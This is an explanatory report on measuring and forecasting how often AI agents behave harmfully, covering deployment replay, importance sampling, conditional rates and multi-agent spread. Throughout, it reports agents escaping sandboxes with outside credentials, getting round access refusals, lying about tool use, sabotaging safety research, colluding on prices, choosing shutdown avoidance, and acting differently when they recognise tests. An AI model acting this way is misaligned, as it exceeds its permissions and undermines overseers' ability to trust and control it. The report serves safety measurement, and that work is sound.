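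4. They extend the line to the top 1/n of queries and convert the score back into a probability. The result is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

For an invented example, suppose an operator tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of one in 1,000, or 10⁻³, and the top 1% all have at least one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. On a straight line in these scores, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Here that factor is 3/4, because the exponent went from 4 to 3. It then falls to 2.25 and to about 1.69:

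| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Basis |
|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |

To get the chance of at least one harmful output, Jones and colleagues simulate n queries. They draw an elicitation probability for each, using the measured values for ordinary queries and the fitted line for the riskiest, and calculate:

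1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is likely to cause harm.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries. They then used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

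The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had a larger average error, 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line.

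In another experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the harmful choice more likely than not. This experiment is the closest to agents' behaviour, but Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does with more open-ended prompts.

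### When use changes

These forecasts depend on test queries and later queries coming from the same distribution. They also depend on the tail staying straight, which was checked only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. Because the fit uses only ten values, a few unusual queries in the test set can shift it considerably.

Ordinary changes in wording can have enormous effects. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to defeat the target models' safeguards. The chance that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully was about one in 8 million when a request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 28% when it asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". The second wording was the worst of the 25 paraphrases, but a large enough group of users could well come up with it.

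The violation rate also depends on the mix of users. *SCARCE* (2026) argues that forecasting by the number of queries doesn't give the rate for a population in which a stated share of users are hostile. Suppose that hostile users send 0.1% of an operator's queries and succeed 1% of the time, while ordinary queries cause a violation once in 10 million. The overall rate is about 10 per million, almost all of it from hostile users. If their share of queries doubles, the overall rate nearly doubles, even though the model is the same. Jones and colleagues didn't test this kind of change, or attackers who adapt to the model.

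The number of runs required is also a problem for agents. To measure an elicitation probability of one in 1,000, an operator might have to run the same task 3,000 times. Doing this for 1,000 tasks takes 3 million runs, as many as the rule of three requires for a bound of one per million. The operator could avoid some of these runs by dropping tasks that soon look unlikely to be among the riskiest.

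### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples by making the harmful output more common and then correcting for it. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of a model by adjusting its internal activity. They sample answers from that version and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe model

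Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to give each of those 50. Each harmful answer then counts as 0.001 of an event, so the estimate for the original model is 0.05 in 500, or one in 10,000. In experiments, this approach matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The method needs access to the model's weights, which a company that rents a model from a vendor doesn't have. It also needs a reliable judge of harm. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason before answering. Long outputs are difficult because the correction multiplies together the ratios of the two models' probabilities for every token (a word or word fragment). If those probabilities differ by just 1% per token, always in the same direction, a 1,000-token output's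 weight in the estimate differs from 1 by a factor of about 21,000. A few outputs with huge weights can then dominate the estimate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained the unsafe version while monitoring how stable the weights remained. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. But when they repeated the estimates on the smaller of their two models, about one in 20 was off by more than a factor of 16. The models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about a large model that works with tools for hours.

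### Replaying past conversations with a new model

A developer that already has users can test a new model on what those users actually asked. OpenAI calls its version of this Deployment Simulation and published it in June 2026. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard everything after it.
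2. Have the new model write the next response, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

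For example, a user might have asked the old model for a train time, which it looked up. The new model gets the same conversation, and a grader checks whether the new model makes up a time and claims to have searched for it. Because the test reuses real conversations, common requests appear as often as they did in real use, so the result forecasts the operational rate without separate weights for each situation.

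Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations whose users allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. The 20 categories covered forbidden content, such as hate and help with violence, and misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools. The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. After the release, it improved the simulation and revised the forecasts, but nobody on the team had yet looked at the production outcomes.

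### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. OpenAI adds that the tail errors can be "roughly 10x larger", which could mean a factor of about 10 or about 15. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. Some of its results show how much the accuracy varied:

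| Behaviour, per 100,000 responses | Old model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast clearly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But it also predicted that calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents the result as a search, would nearly disappear. Calculator hacking actually more than tripled.

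An operator might mainly want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's older test for this, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, and it covers only forbidden content. Williams and colleagues compared it with Deployment Simulation on the 13 cases in which the rate of a forbidden-content category had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 12 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). With so few cases, the 95% interval for the 92% runs from 64% to nearly 100%. When smaller changes are included, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Across all types of misbehaviour, Deployment Simulation got the direction right for 84% of the larger changes.

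Deployment Simulation did less well against the simplest forecast, that the new model will behave like the old one. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in eight. An operator can't know before release which rates will change that much, so the replay is still useful as a warning. If the replay shows little change, though, the old model's measured rate may be the better estimate.

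To find the source of the errors, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would reproduce the actual rates apart from chance, so any larger difference must come from the simulated conditions. Those conditions caused most of the largest errors, partly because the team had generated the responses with different software from the live product. If the simulated conditions had matched the real ones, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked caused the rest. The team had sampled conversations from a long period, and later analysis suggested that using only the most recent ones might have been more accurate.

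The automatic search for new misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. This is only one success, the behaviour was fairly common, and the team already knew about it when they ran the search.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next response may include hundreds of tool calls, and the files and websites it used may have changed since the original run. Rerunning the task on live systems with an unreleased model could also cause the harm the operator is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore use another language model to simulate the tools. If the unreleased model tries to upload a private file, the simulator can report a successful upload without sending the file anywhere.

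They tested this on about 120,000 runs by coding agents inside OpenAI, using GPT-5.4's past runs to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave. A simulator that invents every reply soon contradicts the original task, so they gave it four aids:

- It could read the original run. If the new agent makes the same tool call as the old one, it can get the same reply, including any error message.
- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that didn't need outside access.
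- It could search a database of past tool calls and their replies.
- It had read-only access to network services, so it could check what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the team showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared start of a run and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which ending was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

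The result is less convincing because the judge came from the same model as the simulator. A better test is whether the simulation reproduces known rates of harm. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4, the rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in the real runs, and OpenAI describes them as "just about, within error bars". For GPT-5.5 the paper gives only forecasts, which were higher than GPT-5.4's rates in most categories.

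### Using public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to have their chats published in exchange for free access to older OpenAI models. When the team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5-series models, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

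Sheahan and Carroll extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

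Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, as for the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. A company that deploys agents should therefore replay its own past runs if it can, even if it has only a few thousand.

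### Where a replay can miss harm

A replay contains only situations that have already occurred. If the imagined operator gives its agents a company credit card for the first time, no past run will show what they do with it. The mix of situations can also change. Suppose the operator replays 10,000 runs, in 50 of which websites refused access, and finds no break-ins. The upper bound is 300 break-ins per million runs for that mix of work, but 3 in 50, or 6%, per refusal. If the agents then take on work in which websites refuse access in 20% of runs, the test result would be consistent with as many as 12,000 break-ins per million runs.

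Long runs are also a problem, because the new model continues from a history that the old model wrote. Suppose the new model tends to save passwords in its notes early in a task and misuse them hours later. A replay that starts near the end would miss this, because the old model's notes contain no passwords. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns of conversation, but agents that build on their own work for hours may be different.

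Simulations also can't reliably measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Researchers could sample risky conversations more heavily and weight the results to compensate, as in an audit of suspicious runs, but only if they know which conversations are risky.

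A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Replayed conversations contain few clues that they are tests. When GPT-5.2 was asked to distinguish tests from real conversations, it classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of the traditional tests. Simulated tools can add clues, however. Over a run with hundreds of tool calls, a single reply that contradicts an earlier one could reveal to the agent that its actions have no real effect.

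## Finding the conditions that raise the rate

An overall rate, whether counted or forecast, doesn't show an operator which runs are the dangerous ones. For that it needs conditional rates. A conditional rate is the number of events in the runs that share a condition, divided by the number of those runs. Take blocked tasks, which an agent can't complete within its rules, perhaps because a website refuses access, a file is missing or a piece of code can't pass its tests. The earlier illustrations put all 500 of the imagined operator's events in runs with a refused website. A less tidy month might look like this:

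| | Runs | Events | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocked task | 80,000 | 400 | 0.5% |
| Other runs | 920,000 | 100 | 0.011% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

Blocked runs make up 8% of all runs and contain 80% of the events. Their event rate is about 46 times that of the other runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 37 to 57 if the events are independent. At the rate of the other runs, the 80,000 blocked runs would have contained about nine events. If being blocked causes the difference, giving agents an approved way to stop and report a blocked task could prevent up to 391 events a month.

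The ratio is correct only if the monitor catches the same share of events in both groups. In the audited month it caught 300 of the 500 events. If it had caught 280 of 400 in blocked runs and 20 of 100 in the other runs, the operator would calculate a ratio of 161. Auditing the unflagged blocked runs separately from the other unflagged runs would reveal the error.

### Standardised rates

Suppose that several websites tighten their access rules and the number of blocked runs doubles to 160,000, while the rate of events in each kind of run stays the same. The month now has 891 events, with 800 in blocked runs and about 91 in the other 840,000. The overall rate has risen by 78%, and a manager who saw only that figure might blame the newest model.

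A standardised rate removes the effect of the changed mix. The operator picks a reference month and applies its shares of blocked and other runs to the new month's conditional rates:

standardised rate = 0.08 × rate in blocked runs + 0.92 × rate in other runs

With the new month's rates of 0.5% and 0.011%, this gives 0.05%, the same as before. The calculation can also show an improvement when the total number of events rises. If the rate in the 160,000 blocked runs had fallen to 0.4%, the month would have had 731 events (640 + 91). That is 46% more than in the reference month, but the standardised rate would have fallen by 16%, to 0.042%. The operator should publish both figures, because people would have suffered all 731 events whatever the mix of runs.

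An agent's own behaviour partly causes some of the conditions it faces. A new model that tries three times as many websites per task will meet more refusals, so standardising by refusals would leave some of the harm caused by its persistence out of the comparison. When comparing models, it is safer to standardise by features settled before the run began, such as the type of task.

### Confounding in the logs

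Companies don't hand out tasks at random. They tend to give harder tasks to stronger models, along with wider permissions, and harder tasks are more often blocked. Here are the same 500 events again, divided between two models:

| | Stronger model | Standard model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blocked runs | 270 in 60,000 (0.45%) | 130 in 20,000 (0.65%) |
| Other runs | 10 in 140,000 (0.007%) | 90 in 780,000 (0.012%) |
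| All runs | 280 in 200,000 (0.14%) | 220 in 800,000 (0.028%) |
| Standardised to the whole month | 0.043% | 0.063% |

The stronger model's overall rate is five times as high as the standard model's, even though its rate is lower in both blocked and unblocked runs. This happens because 30% of its runs are blocked, compared with 2.5% of the standard model's. Task difficulty influences both which model gets a run and how likely an event is, which statisticians call confounding. An operator that replaced the stronger model because of its overall rate would probably end up with more events.

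Standardising corrects only for what the operator recorded. If engineers also send the stronger model tasks that look awkward in ways nobody records, the adjusted comparison is still biased. Standardising also cannot separate conditions that always occur together. If every run of the stronger model has wide permissions and no other run does, the operator cannot tell from the log which of the two matters. To find out, the operator would have to give wide permissions to some runs of the standard model, or narrow ones to some runs of the stronger model.

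### Small groups and many comparisons

Dividing the data further soon leaves too few events in each group. Six yes-or-no conditions produce 64 combinations, so 500 events average about eight per combination, and many combinations will have none. Suppose one combination has two events in 1,000 runs. Its rate is 0.2%, four times the overall rate, but a group of that size would have two or more events about 9% of the time even if its true rate matched the overall rate. Among 20 such groups, about two would show a rate at least this high by chance.

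One remedy is partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for a small group towards the average. For example, the operator might treat each group as if it contained 4,000 extra runs with two events, which matches the average rate. The estimate for the small group then becomes (2 + 2) / (1,000 + 4,000), or 0.08%. A group with 100,000 runs and 200 events would barely move, from 0.2% to 0.19%. The operator should add fewer runs if the rates in the large groups differ a lot.

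Testing many conditions at once causes a similar problem. If an analyst tests 40 unrelated conditions at a 5% significance threshold and none of them matters, two will look significant on average, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to 0.125%. This is strict and will miss real effects. An operator with plenty of data can instead search one month's runs freely, write down the few conditions that stand out, and test only those on the next month's runs.

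### Designing an experiment

In an experiment, the operator chooses at random which runs meet the condition, so difficulty and permissions can't determine which ones do. To test the effect of a blocked task, the operator could write two versions of each task that differ only in whether a permitted solution exists, then randomly assign runs to the versions and keep the model, prompt, tools and safeguards the same.

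Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, researchers need to run each version many times. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance threshold, they need about 430 runs of each version. Detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.1% takes about 47,000. This is the main practical reason researchers stage situations in which harm is common. The runs should also cover many tasks, since 500 runs of one task show little about others.

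Changing one factor at a time can miss a dangerous combination. In a factorial design, the operator tests every combination of several factors. Here are invented results for 2,000 runs, 500 of each combination:

| | Narrow permissions | Wide permissions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Task has a permitted solution | 1% | 2% |
| Task is blocked | 4% | 20% |

Testing one factor at a time from the safest combination would show that wide permissions add one percentage point and a blocked task adds three. Adding these effects predicts a rate of 5% for both together, and treating them as multipliers predicts 8%. The actual rate is 20%, which indicates an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. In a design like this one, an interaction estimate has about twice the standard error of an estimate of a single factor's average effect, so equal precision takes about four times as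 many runs.

Anthropic's experience is a reason to accept that drawback. Its tests before release hadn't revealed misbehaviour as severe as that in its cybersecurity incidents. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic explains that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no permitted solution.

### Tasks with no permitted solution

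Anthropic now tests this condition on a large scale. It placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to confine an agent, and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox:

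| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The gap between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is about four scenarios in 1,800, so it doesn't show which model is safer.

A lower figure for Opus 5.5 that circulated earlier is secondhand and unconfirmed. The Free Press Journal, largely relaying reporting by Axios, attributes it to the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. It reports that Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs in adversarial tests where it couldn't complete the task otherwise. The article doesn't give the number of runs or define an attempt. Any use of outside credentials would normally count as an attempt, so a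 rate of attempts below 3.3% suggests that the two tests used different scenarios or definitions.

The Free Press Journal also points out that developers run so many tests that a low failure rate could still produce tens of thousands of incidents. At a rate of 1.5%, 20,000 incidents would take about 1.3 million tests that are impossible to complete within the rules. The rate applies only under that condition, so applying it to a developer's whole workload would repeat the mistake that standardisation is meant to correct.

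These sandbox experiments compare models, not conditions. To show that an impossible task raises the rate, we would also need the rate for solvable tasks in the same sandbox. The closest comparison comes from training. *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. These rates are far below 39% or even 3%, but they are observational, and the model, environment and definition all differ.

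Anthropic also built a replica of its Mythos 5 incident, a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for uploading malicious software, which follows fairly naturally from an instruction to break into something. The argument is less reassuring about blocked tasks in general, because office agents encounter them too.

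### Denied access in ordinary work

In OpenAI's Medicare incident, an agent that was refused access tried another way in, although its work had nothing to do with hacking. The Indian Express describes recent incidents at several developers in which agents also found ways around restrictions.

This evidence is observational and comes only from cases that went wrong. Nobody outside the companies knows how many agents met a refusal and stopped. If agents meet refusals in half of all runs, finding one in half of the harmful runs would not suggest that refusals make harm more likely. The incident does show that the behaviour can occur in routine research, which a hacking exercise can't.

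To turn such cases into a rate, an operator would take every run with a refusal and record whether the agent then stopped, reported the problem, repeated the request, looked for the information elsewhere or got around the refusal. Only getting around the refusal crosses a boundary. A monitor that followed Chetan Arora's advice to treat any second attempt after a refusal as a red flag would often flag ordinary diligence, such as looking for the same figures on another public website. If the imagined operator's agents try another route in 30,000 of their 80,000 blocked runs, and all 400 events are among those, the monitor would have a precision of 1.3%.

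A replay with simulated tools could test the effect of the refusal itself. The operator would copy 1,000 past runs up to the point where the agent requests access, then have the simulated website refuse access in a random half of them and grant it in the other half. The operator would have to count every kind of harmful event in the rest of each run. An agent that has been granted access has no reason to break in, so the result of comparing only break-ins would be known in advance.

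Permissions can also change while an agent is in use. Arora describes agents that gradually gain access to more tools without anyone reassessing whether that access still suits the original task. An operator that records permissions only when it sets up an agent would then assign later events to the wrong condition.

### Pressure, incentives and conflicting goals

*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether an agent that has a safe way to work will use a dangerous one under pressure. It divides pressure into six dimensions with 55 levels of intensity each, for 330 settings in all. In a workplace, the pressure might be a close deadline or a threatened loss of funding. Varying the intensity can show whether risky behaviour rises steadily or jumps at some point, which a simple comparison of pressure with no pressure can't. A full factorial design would be impossible because the six dimensions have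 about 28 billion combinations of levels.

Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on PropensityScore, the benchmark's measure of risky choices. Models with low initial scores also behaved much more dangerously as the pressure rose. These experimental results are good evidence that pressure can make models behave more dangerously. The 79.0% does not show how often the same model would cause harm in a normal office, where few tasks combine heavy pressure with a readily available dangerous tool. The results also cover only models from 2025.

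*PropensityBench* also found that scores consistently rose when the names of the tools no longer signalled danger. The paper interprets this as a sign of shallow safety training, since the models seem to react more to warning words than to what a tool does. Real business software rarely labels its functions as dangerous. A company that tests its agents with a tool called "delete_all_customer_data" and then deploys them with one called "sync_records" may therefore underestimate how often they will behave harmfully. Testing with randomly changed names takes little work, because the tools themselves can stay the same.

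The benchmark also showed a large gap between what models knew about safety policies and what they did. In an example from Anthropic involving a commercial incentive, Claude Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing in a simulated business, although it had earlier called the practice unethical.

That business test set profit against a rule, but an assigned task can also conflict with a tendency the model acquired in training. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company and tested whether they would sabotage AI safety research. This setup can show whether sabotage occurs, but attributing it to a conflict of goals requires a matched control, such as an equally difficult project on a neutral subject. Without one, poor safety research could be sabotage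 or a mistake. The result would be most relevant to companies that use agents for AI research, and of little use for predicting how an agent that books travel would behave.

### Whether the situation seems real

In July 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had apparently attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

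Some of the new evidence comes from resampling, an experiment on a single transcript. The researchers return to a chosen point in the run, edit the evidence the model sees, and let it continue many times. They then compare its actions with those in continuations from the unedited transcript. Everything before the chosen point stays the same, so a difference in behaviour must come from the edit or from chance.

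The three models responded differently:

- When the evidence made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but its actions didn't change meaningfully. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Opus 4.7 already recognised that its target was a real company. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
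- The internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. In most of the resampled continuations it carried on, so its restraint may have been luck.

The internal model's incident was a single run, which isn't enough to distinguish a tendency from an accident. If Anthropic had relied on the original transcripts, it might have concluded that this model reliably stops once it recognises that a target is real.

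Resampling gives strong evidence about cause within one history, but it can't provide a general rate. The researchers chose these transcripts because they ended in harm, and by the point of the edit the model may already have spent hours building up reasons to continue. The results do affect which conditions an operator should record. What an agent appears to believe is a poor choice because it is partly an outcome of the run. The evidence available to the agent and the terms of its authorisation are better because somebody else sets them.

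A model can also behave differently when it suspects a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, as thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This suggests that recognising tests made the model look slightly safer than it was. He also suggests that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, it would ask the same question in real use, and the results from tests without the suppression would be about right.

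In the replica of the Mythos 5 incident, recognising the simulation could instead have raised the rate of harmful actions. Newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A model that treats a simulation as permission will do more harm in a test than in the real world, provided it can tell them apart.

Suspecting a test also seems to influence newer models more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema compares the share of audit transcripts in which internal signs that the model recognised a test were connected to a concrete choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

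The objection is sound because the effect could be large. Suppose a test finds harmful behaviour in 3% of runs, and the agent recognises that it is being tested in 43% of runs. If recognition always prevents harm, and the recognised scenarios are otherwise like the rest, the rate without recognition would be 3% / 0.57, or about 5.3%. If recognition encourages harm, the rate without it would be below 3%. Running the same scenarios with and without suppressing that recognition, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6, would help distinguish these cases, although suppression may also disrupt other parts of the model's reasoning.

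### Competition and handoffs between agents

Some conditions exist only when agents work together. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 risks in groups of agents. They ran several trials of each condition, keeping the agents' roles, prompts and objectives the same and changing only features of the interaction, such as who could communicate with whom, whether one agent had authority, or what the incentives were.

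In one simulation, agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time and could pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue. The researchers varied the fee to see how often a few agents monopolised the cheap supply and left others with unfinished jobs. In another simulation, agents selling goods came to keep prices high, although they had no explicit channel for coordination. Warnings against collusion or unfairness often did not stop such behaviour when agents still gained from it and nothing in the environment prevented it.

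Handoffs cause other problems, because an agent later in the chain may see only what the previous one passed on. An agent with private information could leave out or distort details to improve its own result, and the next agent would act on a false report. When one agent had a mark of authority, later agents consistently dropped plans that met the required standards in favour of that agent's position.

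In the results on unclear instructions, groups of agents performed well when their assignments were very clear. They also performed well when the assignments were very vague, because the agents then worked out a division of labour themselves. They performed worst in between, where their attempts to adapt clashed with their assigned roles. An experiment that tested only the two extremes would have found no problem, so a factor that might have its worst effect in the middle of its range needs at least three levels.

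The experimental evidence gives good reason to record group structure as a condition, but applying it to ordinary use takes more care. Many of the outcomes Huang and colleagues studied, such as duplicated work or failure to reach agreement, are poor performance and wouldn't meet an operator's definition of a harmful event, though price-fixing might. Contact with another agent's harmful behaviour is also a condition, but it makes runs depend on one another, so simple comparisons of rates aren't enough.

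### What carries over from staged scenarios

Critics of staged scenarios object that researchers build them to produce misbehaviour. The tasks are impossible, the agent has an easy way to misbehave, and the usual safeguards are often off, as they were in AISI's July test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 confirms that tests of the model as an agent in Claude Code and in computer use ran without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Rates in staged scenarios will therefore usually be much higher than in ordinary use.

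The usual reply is that such experiments measure differences between conditions better than absolute rates, because a comparison is still informative if the scenario exaggerates the danger equally with and without a blocked task. Results for two of Anthropic's models partly support this. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos 5.1 in both the sandbox scenarios (39% against 21%) and the replica of the incident (80% against 30%), but the ratio between the two models' rates was 1.9 in the first test and 2.7 in the second. Since two staged tests by the same company gave different ratios, an operator shouldn't expect either ratio to match its own logs.

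High rates make the problem worse, because a rate can't rise above 100%. Suppose switching off a safeguard raises the rate of harmful behaviour in a staged test from 80% to 95%. The rate rises by a factor of only 1.19, but the odds (harmful runs divided by harmless ones) rise from 4 to 19, a factor of 4.75. If the ordinary rate is 0.05%, the first factor predicts that switching off the safeguard would raise it to 0.06%, and the second predicts 0.24%. The experiment can't show which prediction is right, because both factors fit its results equally well.

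Tests can also understate the rate of harmful behaviour, because testers can't stage conditions they haven't thought of. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company has extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but acknowledges that the testing still has limits. Scenarios copied from past incidents are realistic, but a developer may have trained its newer models to avoid those mistakes. A low rate in these scenarios could then understate how often the model behaves harmfully on an unfamiliar blocked task.

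An operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by running experiments in its ordinary work. It shouldn't put temptations in front of agents that have access to real systems, but it can assign a protective measure at random. For example, half of its agents could receive a standing instruction to stop and report whenever they can't complete a task within the rules. With 80,000 blocked runs a month, each half would have about 40,000. If the instruction cuts the rate from 0.5% to 0.25%, there will be about 200 events in one half and 100 in the other. Even a monitor that catches 60% of them would flag about 120 in one half and 60 in the other, a difference well beyond chance. The operator would also need to audit unflagged runs in both halves, because an instruction that only made harmful behaviour harder to detect would look just as successful.

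## Measuring spread between agents and to outside systems

Comparisons between conditions treat runs as separate, so they can't measure how harmful behaviour spreads from one agent to another. Epidemiology has useful terms for this. An exposure is an agent's contact with another agent's harmful behaviour. An index case is harmful behaviour that arose without an exposure, and a secondary case is harmful behaviour that an exposure caused.

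### Routes of spread

Harmful behaviour can pass between agents in several ways:

- Messages: one agent tells another how to get around a blocked website.
- Shared files: an agent saves a script that contains a stolen password, and another agent runs it.
- Memory: an agent reads the script, makes a note of the password and uses it in a later task.
- Tools: an agent changes the settings of a shared tool, which affects every agent that uses it.
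- Delegated tasks: an agent hands a forbidden step to a helper. Agents that receive such requests tend to assume that somebody has authorised them, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out.

According to the same source, organisations rarely link their agents on purpose, but agents that work for different employees may be connected through shared documents, calendars or code. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an instruction planted in one file reached 60–80% of the assistants, although they had private memories and could not contact each other.

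Even test runs that look separate may be connected. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. In one, each run has its own container, a closed environment for running software, but the containers share a network by default. The researchers placed three random markers in one container and read all three from another. The same attempt failed in a second set-up, which gives each project its own network. An operator can easily repeat this test on its own systems. The test shows only that a route exists, because the researchers supplied the address, which an agent would have to find for itself.

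### Transmission or a shared cause

Suppose ten agents all delete the same customer's files. They may have copied the behaviour from one agent's log, followed an instruction that each passed to the next, or relied on an error, such as a false statement that the customer had asked for the deletion. They may also have had no contact, and made the same mistake because they run the same model and were given the same badly written task. Closing a communication channel would help in the first three cases but not in the last.

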